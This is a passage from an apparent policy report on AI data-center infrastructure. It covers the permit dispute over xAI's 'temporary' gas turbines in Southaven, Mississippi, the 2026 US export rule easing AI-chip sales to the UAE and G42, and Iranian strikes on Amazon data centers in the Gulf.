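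xAI argued that turbines on site for less than a year needed no air permit, and the Shelby County Health Department, which enforces air pollution rules in Memphis, initially agreed. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, says xAI installed and operated at least 35 turbines without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

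In July 2025, 13 months after the first generators arrived, the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction, a chemical process that can often remove over 90% of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. These gases help form smog.

### Across the state line

That same month an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power plant. Colossus 2 is about a mile away, in Tennessee. Whatever the company's reasons for choosing the Southaven site, it has a different air regulator because it is across the state line.

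On July 25, 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it planned to install turbines in Southaven. Four days later, MDEQ replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt from permits. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be there less than 12 months. The first three were on site by August 1, according to emails from xAI's consultant. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, attached those emails to its *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against xAI over the plant.

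The number of temporary turbines at Southaven then grew quickly:

| Date | Turbines | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 18 | Consultant's emails to MDEQ |
| December 2025 | 27 | Consultant's emails to MDEQ |
| April 2026 | 33 | Aerial photographs |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 69 | Company statement |

Meanwhile, xAI was seeking a permit for a permanent plant on the same land. It applied in August 2025 and revised the application in January, and MDEQ issued a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026. The NAACP (2026) objected that the hearing took place on Election Day, nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, reported that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week before the decision. That discussion alone is weak evidence of political pressure,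 since MDEQ had by then had the application for six months.

The March permit didn't cover the temporary turbines, but xAI kept adding them. On July 30 the company and MDEQ agreed on a timetable for removing them. xAI announced that it would remove all 69 by July 2027 and replace them with a permitted 1.2 GW plant.

Because each turbine gets its own 12 months, the company could run a "temporary" power plant for almost two years. MDEQ also let 13 turbines stay past their original deadlines, some by as much as five months, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. MDEQ explained that these turbines could meet the emission limits in the permanent plant's permit and would stop by the end of 2026. Keeping the cleanest turbines longest makes sense for air quality, but the agency's own exemption depended on the deadline it extended.

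### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a stationary source that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The permit requires the same kind of checks on air quality and pollution controls as in Texas. Mississippi's own rules, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved, require permits for smaller stationary sources too. The state exempts mobile sources but has no general exemption for temporary ones.

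Mississippi's rules don't define "mobile source," so the dispute turns on the EPA's definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. A turbine on a trailer can't propel itself, so it would have to be a nonroad engine, like a portable generator on a construction site. But the EPA excludes from that category any engine that has to meet its standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards apply to gas turbines that burn more than 10 MMBtu of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW, and the smallest turbines at Southaven generate 13 MW.

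The EPA addressed trailers when it updated its turbine standards in January 2026. It wrote that a turbine can be stationary even if it sits on a vehicle for portability, and that it had historically treated portable turbines this way. According to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the smallest model is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and xAI installed its turbines on concrete pads with gas, water and electric lines.

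Shelby County's permit covers 15 of these smaller turbines and requires catalytic controls, while the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) exempted 14 turbines of the same model a few miles away.

xAI's best argument is that it asked MDEQ, the responsible agency, and got written approval before installing anything. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown accepted that MDEQ had told xAI its position but ruled that the agency's view didn't bind the court. She found that the turbines aren't mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Her reading is hard to fault, given what the EPA's definition excludes. MDEQ's approval may matter more if the court has to set a penalty, because a company that followed its regulator's advice is less to blame than one that hid its turbines.

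### What the turbines emit

The emission figures in the lawsuit, like those for Monarch, are for potential emissions. The NAACP's engineer estimated that 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and that 33 could emit 2,508 tons, both far above the 250-ton threshold. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of over 5,000 tons in total, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde.

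Actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. Thermal images taken from the air in October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines operating. The NAACP calls the plant by far the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, but it compares the plant's potential emissions with the 743 tons that the next largest source actually emitted. With 27 turbines, the plant would have to emit at least 43% of its potential emissions to be the largest source.

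Pollution controls greatly affect how much the turbines emit. In April 2026, only the 14 smallest turbines had catalytic systems. According to xAI's consultant, the larger ones used water injection, which also reduces nitrogen oxides but usually by less. Based on the company's own modeling, the permanent 1.2 GW plant would emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Per megawatt, that is about a tenth of the estimate for the 27 temporary turbines, so the permit process would have meaningfully reduced emissions.

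The two sides also disagree about air quality. The NAACP says ozone monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded levels above the federal standard for several years. xAI replies, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), that the area officially meets the standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It also says that monitoring and expert modeling show the turbines haven't caused any violations.

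Both accounts of ozone could be accurate, because an area's official status doesn't change automatically when its monitors record higher levels. Neither shows how much pollution the turbines add, since ozone forms from many sources' emissions and the high readings began before the Southaven plant opened. According to Particle News, residents have cited a University of Tennessee study linking xAI's earlier turbines to more air pollution in greater Memphis, but that finding isn't a measure of the air in Southaven now.

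The company's modeling for the permanent plant predicted effects above a regulatory screening level as far as 20 km away. Regulators use this level to help decide whether to study a plant more closely, and exceeding it doesn't mean the air is unsafe. A permit for the temporary turbines would have required emissions monitoring and similar modeling, so exempting them also left residents with less evidence about their exposure.

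The plant's neighbors can judge the noise for themselves. The nearest homes are half a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. A nurse who rented a house less than a mile from the plant wore earplugs to sleep and later moved. In June 2026, residents filed a proposed class action over the noise and its effect on their home values. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rested on "flawed legal theories" (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

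### The federal government sides with xAI

The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters. The NAACP warned xAI, Mississippi and the EPA in February 2026 that it intended to sue over the Southaven turbines, and it sued in April. It wants the court to shut the turbines down until they have permits and to impose penalties.

In June, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the Southaven lawsuit against xAI and to dismiss the case. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, also asked for dismissal, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Stanley said that the US military depended on Grok, xAI's chatbot, and had used it in attacks on Iran.

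In October xAI told an appeals court that Grok "would effectively cease to function" if the district court stopped the turbines, and that it would lose billions of dollars. It said the Southaven facilities also supported Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These are strong reasons for a judge to be careful about ordering an immediate shutdown, but they don't affect whether xAI needed a permit.

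Judge Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). Four days later, the Justice Department asked her to declare that the suit couldn't continue over its objection, arguing that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law (Bot Mutiny, *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). This argument doesn't require the government to claim that the turbines are mobile, which would be awkward after what the EPA wrote in January.

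Her October 30 ruling also rejected xAI's argument that private suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. In early November the case was moving forward, but the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

### Information, penalties and time

MDEQ was well informed about the turbines. The consultant told it which models were coming, how much power they could generate and which ones had pollution controls. In September 2025, for example, MDEQ learned that the plant would have 18 turbines with a combined capacity of 400.5 MW. The agency could have required a permit at any point but kept to its reading of the law. Its independence is harder to judge, although a state agency may find it hard to act against a project the governor publicly defends.

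The public learned of the exemption quickly too, when Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025) reported it within a week. But people had no formal chance to comment on the temporary turbines because there was no permit application.

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. Based on the Carnegie researchers' estimate of what a year's delay costs, a 100 MW data center loses about $1.5 million for each day of delay, 12 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A court might count every turbine as a separate violation. But the average turbine at Southaven in early 2026 supplied about 18 MW, and a day's delay for that much capacity would cost around $270,000, still more than twice the maximum penalty. A company that cared only about money could rationally build first and pay the fine later. An order to shut down the turbines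 would be a much greater threat, but the NAACP was still waiting for one more than a year after the first turbines arrived.

Much of the incentive to build before getting a permit comes from permits taking longer than construction. xAI got its first Memphis site running in about four months, while MDEQ took six and a half months to approve the permanent Southaven plant. Texas has approved some gas plants within weeks. If Mississippi had offered permits that quickly for turbines with catalytic controls, xAI would have had much less to gain from an exemption, and its neighbors would have had enforceable limits from the start.

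The county, MDEQ and the EPA could regulate the turbines' exhaust, and Judge Brown could order the turbines shut off, but none of them had authority over the AI models xAI was training. They could not require a safety test or stop a model's release. A shutdown would affect every model that relied on the turbines, whether the model was safe or dangerous. The Pentagon cited the models' capabilities, but only as a reason to keep the turbines running.

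## Abu Dhabi: a Gulf campus and United States chip licenses

Most buyers need a US export license to bring Nvidia chips into the UAE, but developers don't need one to bring them into Texas or Mississippi. The UAE has gas, land, money and a record of building quickly, and in May 2025 it agreed with the United States to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in Abu Dhabi. It then waited more than a year for permission to buy most of the chips. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for a short list of buyers, including the Emirati company building the campus. Critics called this a giveaway, and the text of the rule supports them on some points but not others.

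### The campus and its first gigawatt

The US and UAE governments planned a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its capacity would be about a quarter of the combined capacity of the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's data. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply it. The country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, already provides about a quarter of the UAE's electricity to existing customers, so most of the extra power would probably have to come from gas and solar.

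G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. The first 1 GW is called Stargate UAE. Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is putting up the buildings. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the site, Nvidia will supply the chips and Cisco the networking equipment, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. US controls depend partly on who receives the chips, so equipping a site meant for an American developer has required US permission to supply an Emirati company.

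OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised 200 MW in 2026. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, said the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). The phase missed that date. On November 23, 2026, Epoch AI still counted no chips in operation, though it expected the 200 MW to open in December. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the two buildings for this phase were complete. They may still need chips, cooling and weeks of testing, so their completion doesn't establish that the site is running.

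Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, about 18 months earlier. The Carnegie researchers estimated that a new UAE site takes 22 months from approval to first operation, so Stargate UAE could still match their estimate despite the war with Iran. The war has led the UAE to revise its plans for the campus, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

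Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt will be running in early 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion. It would have computing power equal to about 2 million H100 chips, twice what Abilene has now. The latest satellite image behind that forecast is from November 2025, when there was no clear sign of work on a third building.

### G42's owner and its ties to China

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he chairs a government council on AI. An Emirati inspector who found a problem at a G42 data center would have to report it to a government where the man who controls the company is one of the most powerful people.

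American officials have worried more about China, the UAE's largest trading partner. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) refers to G42's reported ties to Huawei, a Chinese company whose chips compete with Nvidia's, and to warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's wider relationship with China. Officials fear that Chinese companies could use Abu Dhabi to obtain chips they can't buy directly, or to gain the use of them.

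G42 has tried to reassure the United States. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy quotes Xiao saying in January 2026 that G42 had spent more than two years establishing a record as a reliable partner.

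These steps gave the United States some influence over G42 before the campus existed. The company needed American chips badly enough to change its suppliers and accept an American director. But its owner still answers to the Emirati state, which has its own reasons to stay on good terms with China.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the May 2025 framework

The United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips bound for the UAE since 2023. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, sorts destinations into country groups and applied the requirement to several of them. One was Country Group D:4, for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which included the UAE.

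In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. Exports of these chips to the UAE still needed a license, because BIS went back to enforcing the older requirement for countries in D:4, as the law firm Covington explains.

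Two days later, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to unveil the campus. The announcement came with a new framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, the transfer of chips to people who aren't allowed to have them. The two governments agreed to improve "know-your-customer" checks on who uses the computing power, and to reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

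*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) describes an annual quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. A gigawatt of data center capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to a policy memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The quota would fill about one new gigawatt a year. G42's share, 100,000 chips, would fill about 200 MW, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase.

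The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate sites in the United States. Earlier in 2025, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy. That pledge is more than twice the UAE's annual economic output, so it is better to judge it by what the UAE actually spends.

The framework didn't license any chips. In June 2025, US officials still hadn't decided what security conditions to set or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

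### The November 2025 licenses and their conditions

The US Department of Commerce gave the first large approvals on November 19, 2025. It authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips (the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

By the Middle East Institute's ratio, 35,000 chips would fill about 70 MW of capacity; Just Security estimates 100 MW. Either way, G42 had permission for enough chips to fill no more than half of the first phase. Humain, which had talked of 600,000 chips over three years, was even further from its goal.

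Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements." BIS said it would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). But Commerce didn't publish the requirements, so only their general subjects are known. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morgan Lewis, refers to rules on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion in earlier authorizations. Just Security adds that licenses limited remote access from China.

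The Middle East Institute, which supported the chip sales, wanted Commerce to publish the requirements so that companies would know what to build. Publishing them would also have let outsiders judge whether they were adequate. Some details of a site's defenses should stay secret, but a rule on which customers may rent its chips can be public.

G42 also offered a monitoring system, which the embassy calls a Common Operating Picture. It uses cryptography to track the work running on G42's American chips and is meant to let US officials check in real time that only authorized customers are using them. If it works, US officials could learn more about the use of a data center in Abu Dhabi than Texas officials know about the one in Abilene. However, G42 is still piloting the system, and Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who praised it, described it as voluntary, so it is most useful while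 G42 wants something from Washington.

G42 wanted American chips, which gave the United States leverage. Commerce reportedly approved the November sales only after pressing the UAE to make good on its investment pledges, according to Just Security. Although the UAE could put up buildings quickly, it had to wait for American licenses to get the chips. In May 2026, a year after the framework, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch had arrived.

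### What the July 2026 rule changed

The BIS rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. It removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to A:5, alongside traditional US allies in Europe and Asia.

The move makes many goods easier to export. Before it, for example, a company couldn't use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone with controlled missile technology at an Emirati trade fair. Members of A:5 can also receive some military, space and industrial goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which replaces individual licenses with record-keeping and other conditions.

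Leaving D:4 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips as well. BIS kept it for the UAE and made an exception for buyers it had approved by name. A sale is license-free only if the final recipient and every end user appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8:

| Approved recipients | AI chips without a license | Other goods under STA | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
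| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

State-owned corporations and government contractors don't count as government agencies. A private hospital in Dubai that wanted its own Nvidia servers would still need a license, while Microsoft could install the same servers nearby without one. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, also needs licenses. BIS wrote that it intends to review its applications favorably, but Morgan Lewis points out that this statement is in the rule's introduction and not in the regulation itself.

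Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses, have no stated role. BIS is supposed to consider how well an applicant complies with export controls, but 30 days is a short time to investigate a company with customers in several countries.

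### The April 2027 deadline

BIS said in the introduction that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. It didn't define the phrase. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. A company could also become American in a weaker sense by registering in Delaware while the same people ran it from Abu Dhabi.

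Under the binding text, the authorization expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The text doesn't mention G42 becoming an American company. BIS would have to act to keep G42 on the list even after such a change, and it could also extend the deadline if G42 had changed nothing.

If the authorization lapsed, G42 would need licenses for new chips. It could presumably keep using the chips it had already installed, because the requirement applies only to exporting or transferring chips. The deadline threatens G42's business more than the campus, since Stargate UAE could continue with a different owner. OpenAI and Oracle are on the list, and their entries have no expiry date.

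### How much oversight the United States gave up

Researchers behind the Carnegie cost model co-wrote the fullest criticism of the rule, published in Just Security. They argue that the UAE now has "near-unfettered access" to advanced American AI technology, and that the administration gave up control over computing power in return for very little.

Law firms read the change more narrowly. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* emphasizes that BIS must approve recipients by name. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautions against headlines that suggest broad new access. Both are right about the text, which gave most Emirati companies no new right to buy AI chips.

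But the short list includes G42, which Patel and colleagues describe as by far the dominant player in the UAE's data center market. Exempting it therefore frees much of the country's likely demand, at least until April 2027. The rule doesn't require G42 to leave 80% for American companies. It also sets no limit on how many chips G42 can buy, a very large change from November 2025, when the company had permission to buy 35,000.

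The critics are also right that the rule removed a source of oversight. A license can require guards, reports and limits on customers, and BIS can refuse the next one if the buyer breaks the terms. Supplement No. 8 attaches no such terms to chip purchases. BIS still has an export control officer in the UAE and can revise the list, but if it learns of a problem after the chips arrive, it has fewer options than if it could have blocked the shipment.

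Turning G42 into a real American company could make up for some of this. The United States would then have authority over G42 through the company's nationality as well as its supply of chips, and could demand records directly from it, including records about chips that had arrived years earlier. How much this would help depends on the definition that BIS didn't provide.

A similar problem affects the protection of AI models from theft. A finished model may have cost billions of dollars to train, but Patel and colleagues note that it fits into a few terabytes, so a thief could copy it without moving any chips. They recommended background checks on staff, limits on how fast data can leave the building, and unannounced inspections. A license could have required all of these measures. For license-free chips, OpenAI and G42 can still agree to them by contract, and OpenAI has a strong interest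 in doing so, but BIS has lost an easy way to require them.

### Whether Chinese companies can rent the chips

Just Security warned that the rule would make it easier for Chinese companies to use American chips remotely, because the licenses that had limited this access no longer applied. This was a serious gap in July 2026.

Approval under Supplement No. 8 doesn't override separate controls on who uses American technology and for what. Sellers still needed a license to supply a Chinese-owned data center in Dubai. According to Covington, they also needed one if they knew someone would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. But neither rule would have covered an ordinary Chinese company that rented G42's chips over the internet to train a shopping assistant.

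BIS addressed much of this gap four months later with its remote access rule, which covers data centers that serve Chinese companies. The rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100 chips is well under 1% of what Epoch AI expects in Stargate UAE's first phase. Being on the list shouldn't exempt G42, because the list doesn't override end-use controls.

This makes the warning much less persuasive than it was in July. But the new rule still depends on what a seller knows, so a Chinese company could rent chips through a front company in a third country. Patel and colleagues give an example from chip manufacturing, where chips that TSMC made for a firm called Sophgo ended up in Huawei's products. They recommend strict identity checks for anyone who rents more than a certain amount of compute.

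Supporters of the chip licenses argue that people exaggerate the risk of physical smuggling, since American companies would operate or use most of the chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, suggested sending someone to count the server racks. That would work well against smuggling, but it would not reveal whether a customer in Shanghai was using the chips remotely.

### The government's reasons and the Trump family's business ties

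The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade mainly by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In the rule, BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and mentioned Emirati investments in the United States.

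The defense partnership is real and can explain why Washington wanted to reward the UAE, but not why the reward had to include chips without security conditions. The claim about export controls is more relevant, but BIS gave no figures on inspections, seizures or prosecutions to support it. BIS also kept the license requirement for most Emirati companies, which suggests it didn't fully trust the country's controls.

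BIS cited war, trade and investment when it explained why the UAE deserved better treatment. It did not list Emirati gas as a reason, though cheap energy may have helped bring OpenAI to Abu Dhabi.

The most damaging criticism is that President Trump's family had a financial tie to Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, the Emirati company that gained most from the rule. Before the November 2025 approvals, Tahnoon, who is also the UAE's national security adviser, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, according to Just Security.

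This is a conflict of interest whether or not it changed any decision. The evidence that it did is circumstantial. One sign is that the only two Emirati businesses on the list are both the sheikh's. But G42 was already the builder of the campus and the obvious local partner, and its licenses still moved slowly for months after he bought the stake. The rule came soon after the UAE supported the United States in a war, which could explain the timing without corruption.

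Export control rules are exempt from the usual public comment period, so BIS didn't have to answer objections before this rule took effect. The decision would have been easier to defend if BIS had published its reasons for finding that G42 qualified and that MGX deserved favorable treatment.

### What the UAE gave and what it gained

Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the rule, and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. That is a fair description of July 2026, but the bargain started years earlier. By July 2026, G42 had already given up Chinese equipment and accepted Microsoft's terms, and the UAE had pledged its $1.4 trillion. The UAE had also joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, in January 2026. The United States got most of this while it was still rationing chips. By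 July it had fewer demands left to make, and it gave up some of its leverage to make new ones.

The UAE gained chips, higher priority for American technology, and easier access to military goods. Under its deal with OpenAI, it would also become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Morgan Lewis notes that the Emirati government may now also avoid some mandatory national security filings when it invests in American technology companies. G42 doesn't get this advantage, because its approval covers only chips.

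The UAE still depends on the United States. The framework reserved most of the chips for American companies, and every new generation of chips will come from the same suppliers under the same export law. BIS can remove a name from the list with another rule, and Just Security expects the arrangement to be vulnerable if relations worsen or a new president takes office. G42 can reduce this risk by buying as many chips as possible before April 2027, but it will need to replace them within a few years.

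Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become a template for Gulf states and other strategic partners, and Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia and Israel will ask for the same treatment. Each new exemption would weaken the UAE's advantage over its neighbors. For now, the Saudi company Humain is not on a list like G42's, even though Commerce authorized both companies to buy the same number of chips in November 2025.

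## The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centers

Iran had already disabled much of Amazon's cloud computing capacity in the UAE and Bahrain when the United States dropped its chip license requirement for G42 in July 2026. The affected data centers ran everyday services such as banking and delivery apps, but Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name, and Emirati officials began to rethink the campus. So far, the war better supports the view that American data centers in the Gulf attract attacks than some people's expectation that they would bring the monarchies more American protection.

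### From the March strikes to stalled talks

The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of March 1, "objects" hit a UAE data center belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS as saying that firefighters then shut off the building's power and its generators.

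AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had struck near one in Bahrain, according to the company updates in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes caused structural damage, and water from the fire suppression systems damaged some equipment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war.

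A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June did not last. On July 21, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of its armed forces, said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The IRGC called this a response to the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim, though Just Security treats the strike as fact. A strike would have interrupted little service, because AWS's Bahrain operation had been unavailable since April.

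The fighting has eased but hasn't stopped. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported in early December that talks were stalled and that the United States was blockading Iranian ports. On December 6, a projectile hit a tanker anchored off the UAE.

### Why the backup design failed

AWS divides its service into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, far enough from the other zones that a fire or power cut shouldn't affect two at once. A bank, for example, can run copies of its software in several zones. If one zone fails, the others take over, often without customers noticing.

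This worked at first in the UAE, which had three zones. After one lost power, most AWS services shifted work away from it and began to recover, according to the company update in IsDown's *Increased error rates* (2026). Then a second zone failed. The third kept running, but some of its services had problems because they relied on the damaged zones.

One zone can't easily do the work of three. It may not have enough spare machines, and many databases accept a change only after a majority of their copies confirm it. With two of the three copies offline, such a database stops accepting changes even if the third copy is undamaged.

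The design protects customers well when failures are independent. If each zone has a 1% chance of being out of service on a given day and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two of the three are out together is about 0.03%. But an attacker who can hit one zone can often hit another the same day, so multiplying the probabilities makes the system look much safer than it is.

### What stopped working, and for how long

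The outages affected AWS's main products, including rented servers, file storage and databases. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists some of the businesses affected, including three large banks (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank), the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery app. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the disruption to banking, payments and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours.

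Companies with a backup in another region recovered fastest. Kong, which makes software that connects companies' applications, switched to another region and had partial service back about a day and a half after the first strike, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026).

Many government agencies, banks and hospitals must by law keep their data inside the country, so they couldn't move it to a working region abroad. Governments often adopt such data residency rules to keep control of important information, but in this case the rules left it within range of Iranian drones. Christian expects that some governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups.

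Customers using AWS's Bahrain region had more warning. After the strike in March, AWS advised them to move out of it, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and made the whole region unavailable. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* warned those who stayed that data stored only in Bahrain could not be recovered.

AWS confirmed in September that some losses were permanent. The company couldn't restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). In November, more than eight months after the first strikes, Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which copies AWS's status feed, still listed a major outage in both regions. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised customers in Bahrain another update in early 2027.

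An AI developer that lost a data center could still have copies of its models elsewhere. But moving a popular chatbot to another region takes thousands of spare chips there, and few companies leave that many idle while demand for compute is high.

### The threat to Stargate UAE and the new plan for the campus

On April 3, an IRGC general released a video with satellite imagery of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." He threatened to attack the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. A few days earlier, the IRGC had named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, according to The Next Web (2026).

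Five months later, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Its sources were six people familiar with the project, including an American official and industry executives. Four of them said the single site would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering building some of the centers underground and storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new designs also included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete.

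G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience, which leaves room for a redesign. The two accounts are also compatible because Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with some added protection, and most of the changes to affect later phases. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan or what it would cost.

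Two people told Reuters that the original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been targeted by Iran during the war. Even a missile aimed at the base could endanger the campus.

A data center is harder to protect than its chips because cooling units, generators and turbines usually stand outside. Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie researchers, points out in Kahn's article that destroying some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Building underground would protect more of the equipment, but Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* puts the cost in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot. At that price, a 500,000-square-foot building would cost over $1 billion, excluding the chips.

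### What the war does to the UAE's advantage

The Carnegie ranking that put the UAE 3.5% ahead of the United States left out the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled two war scenarios for a 100 MW site:

| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
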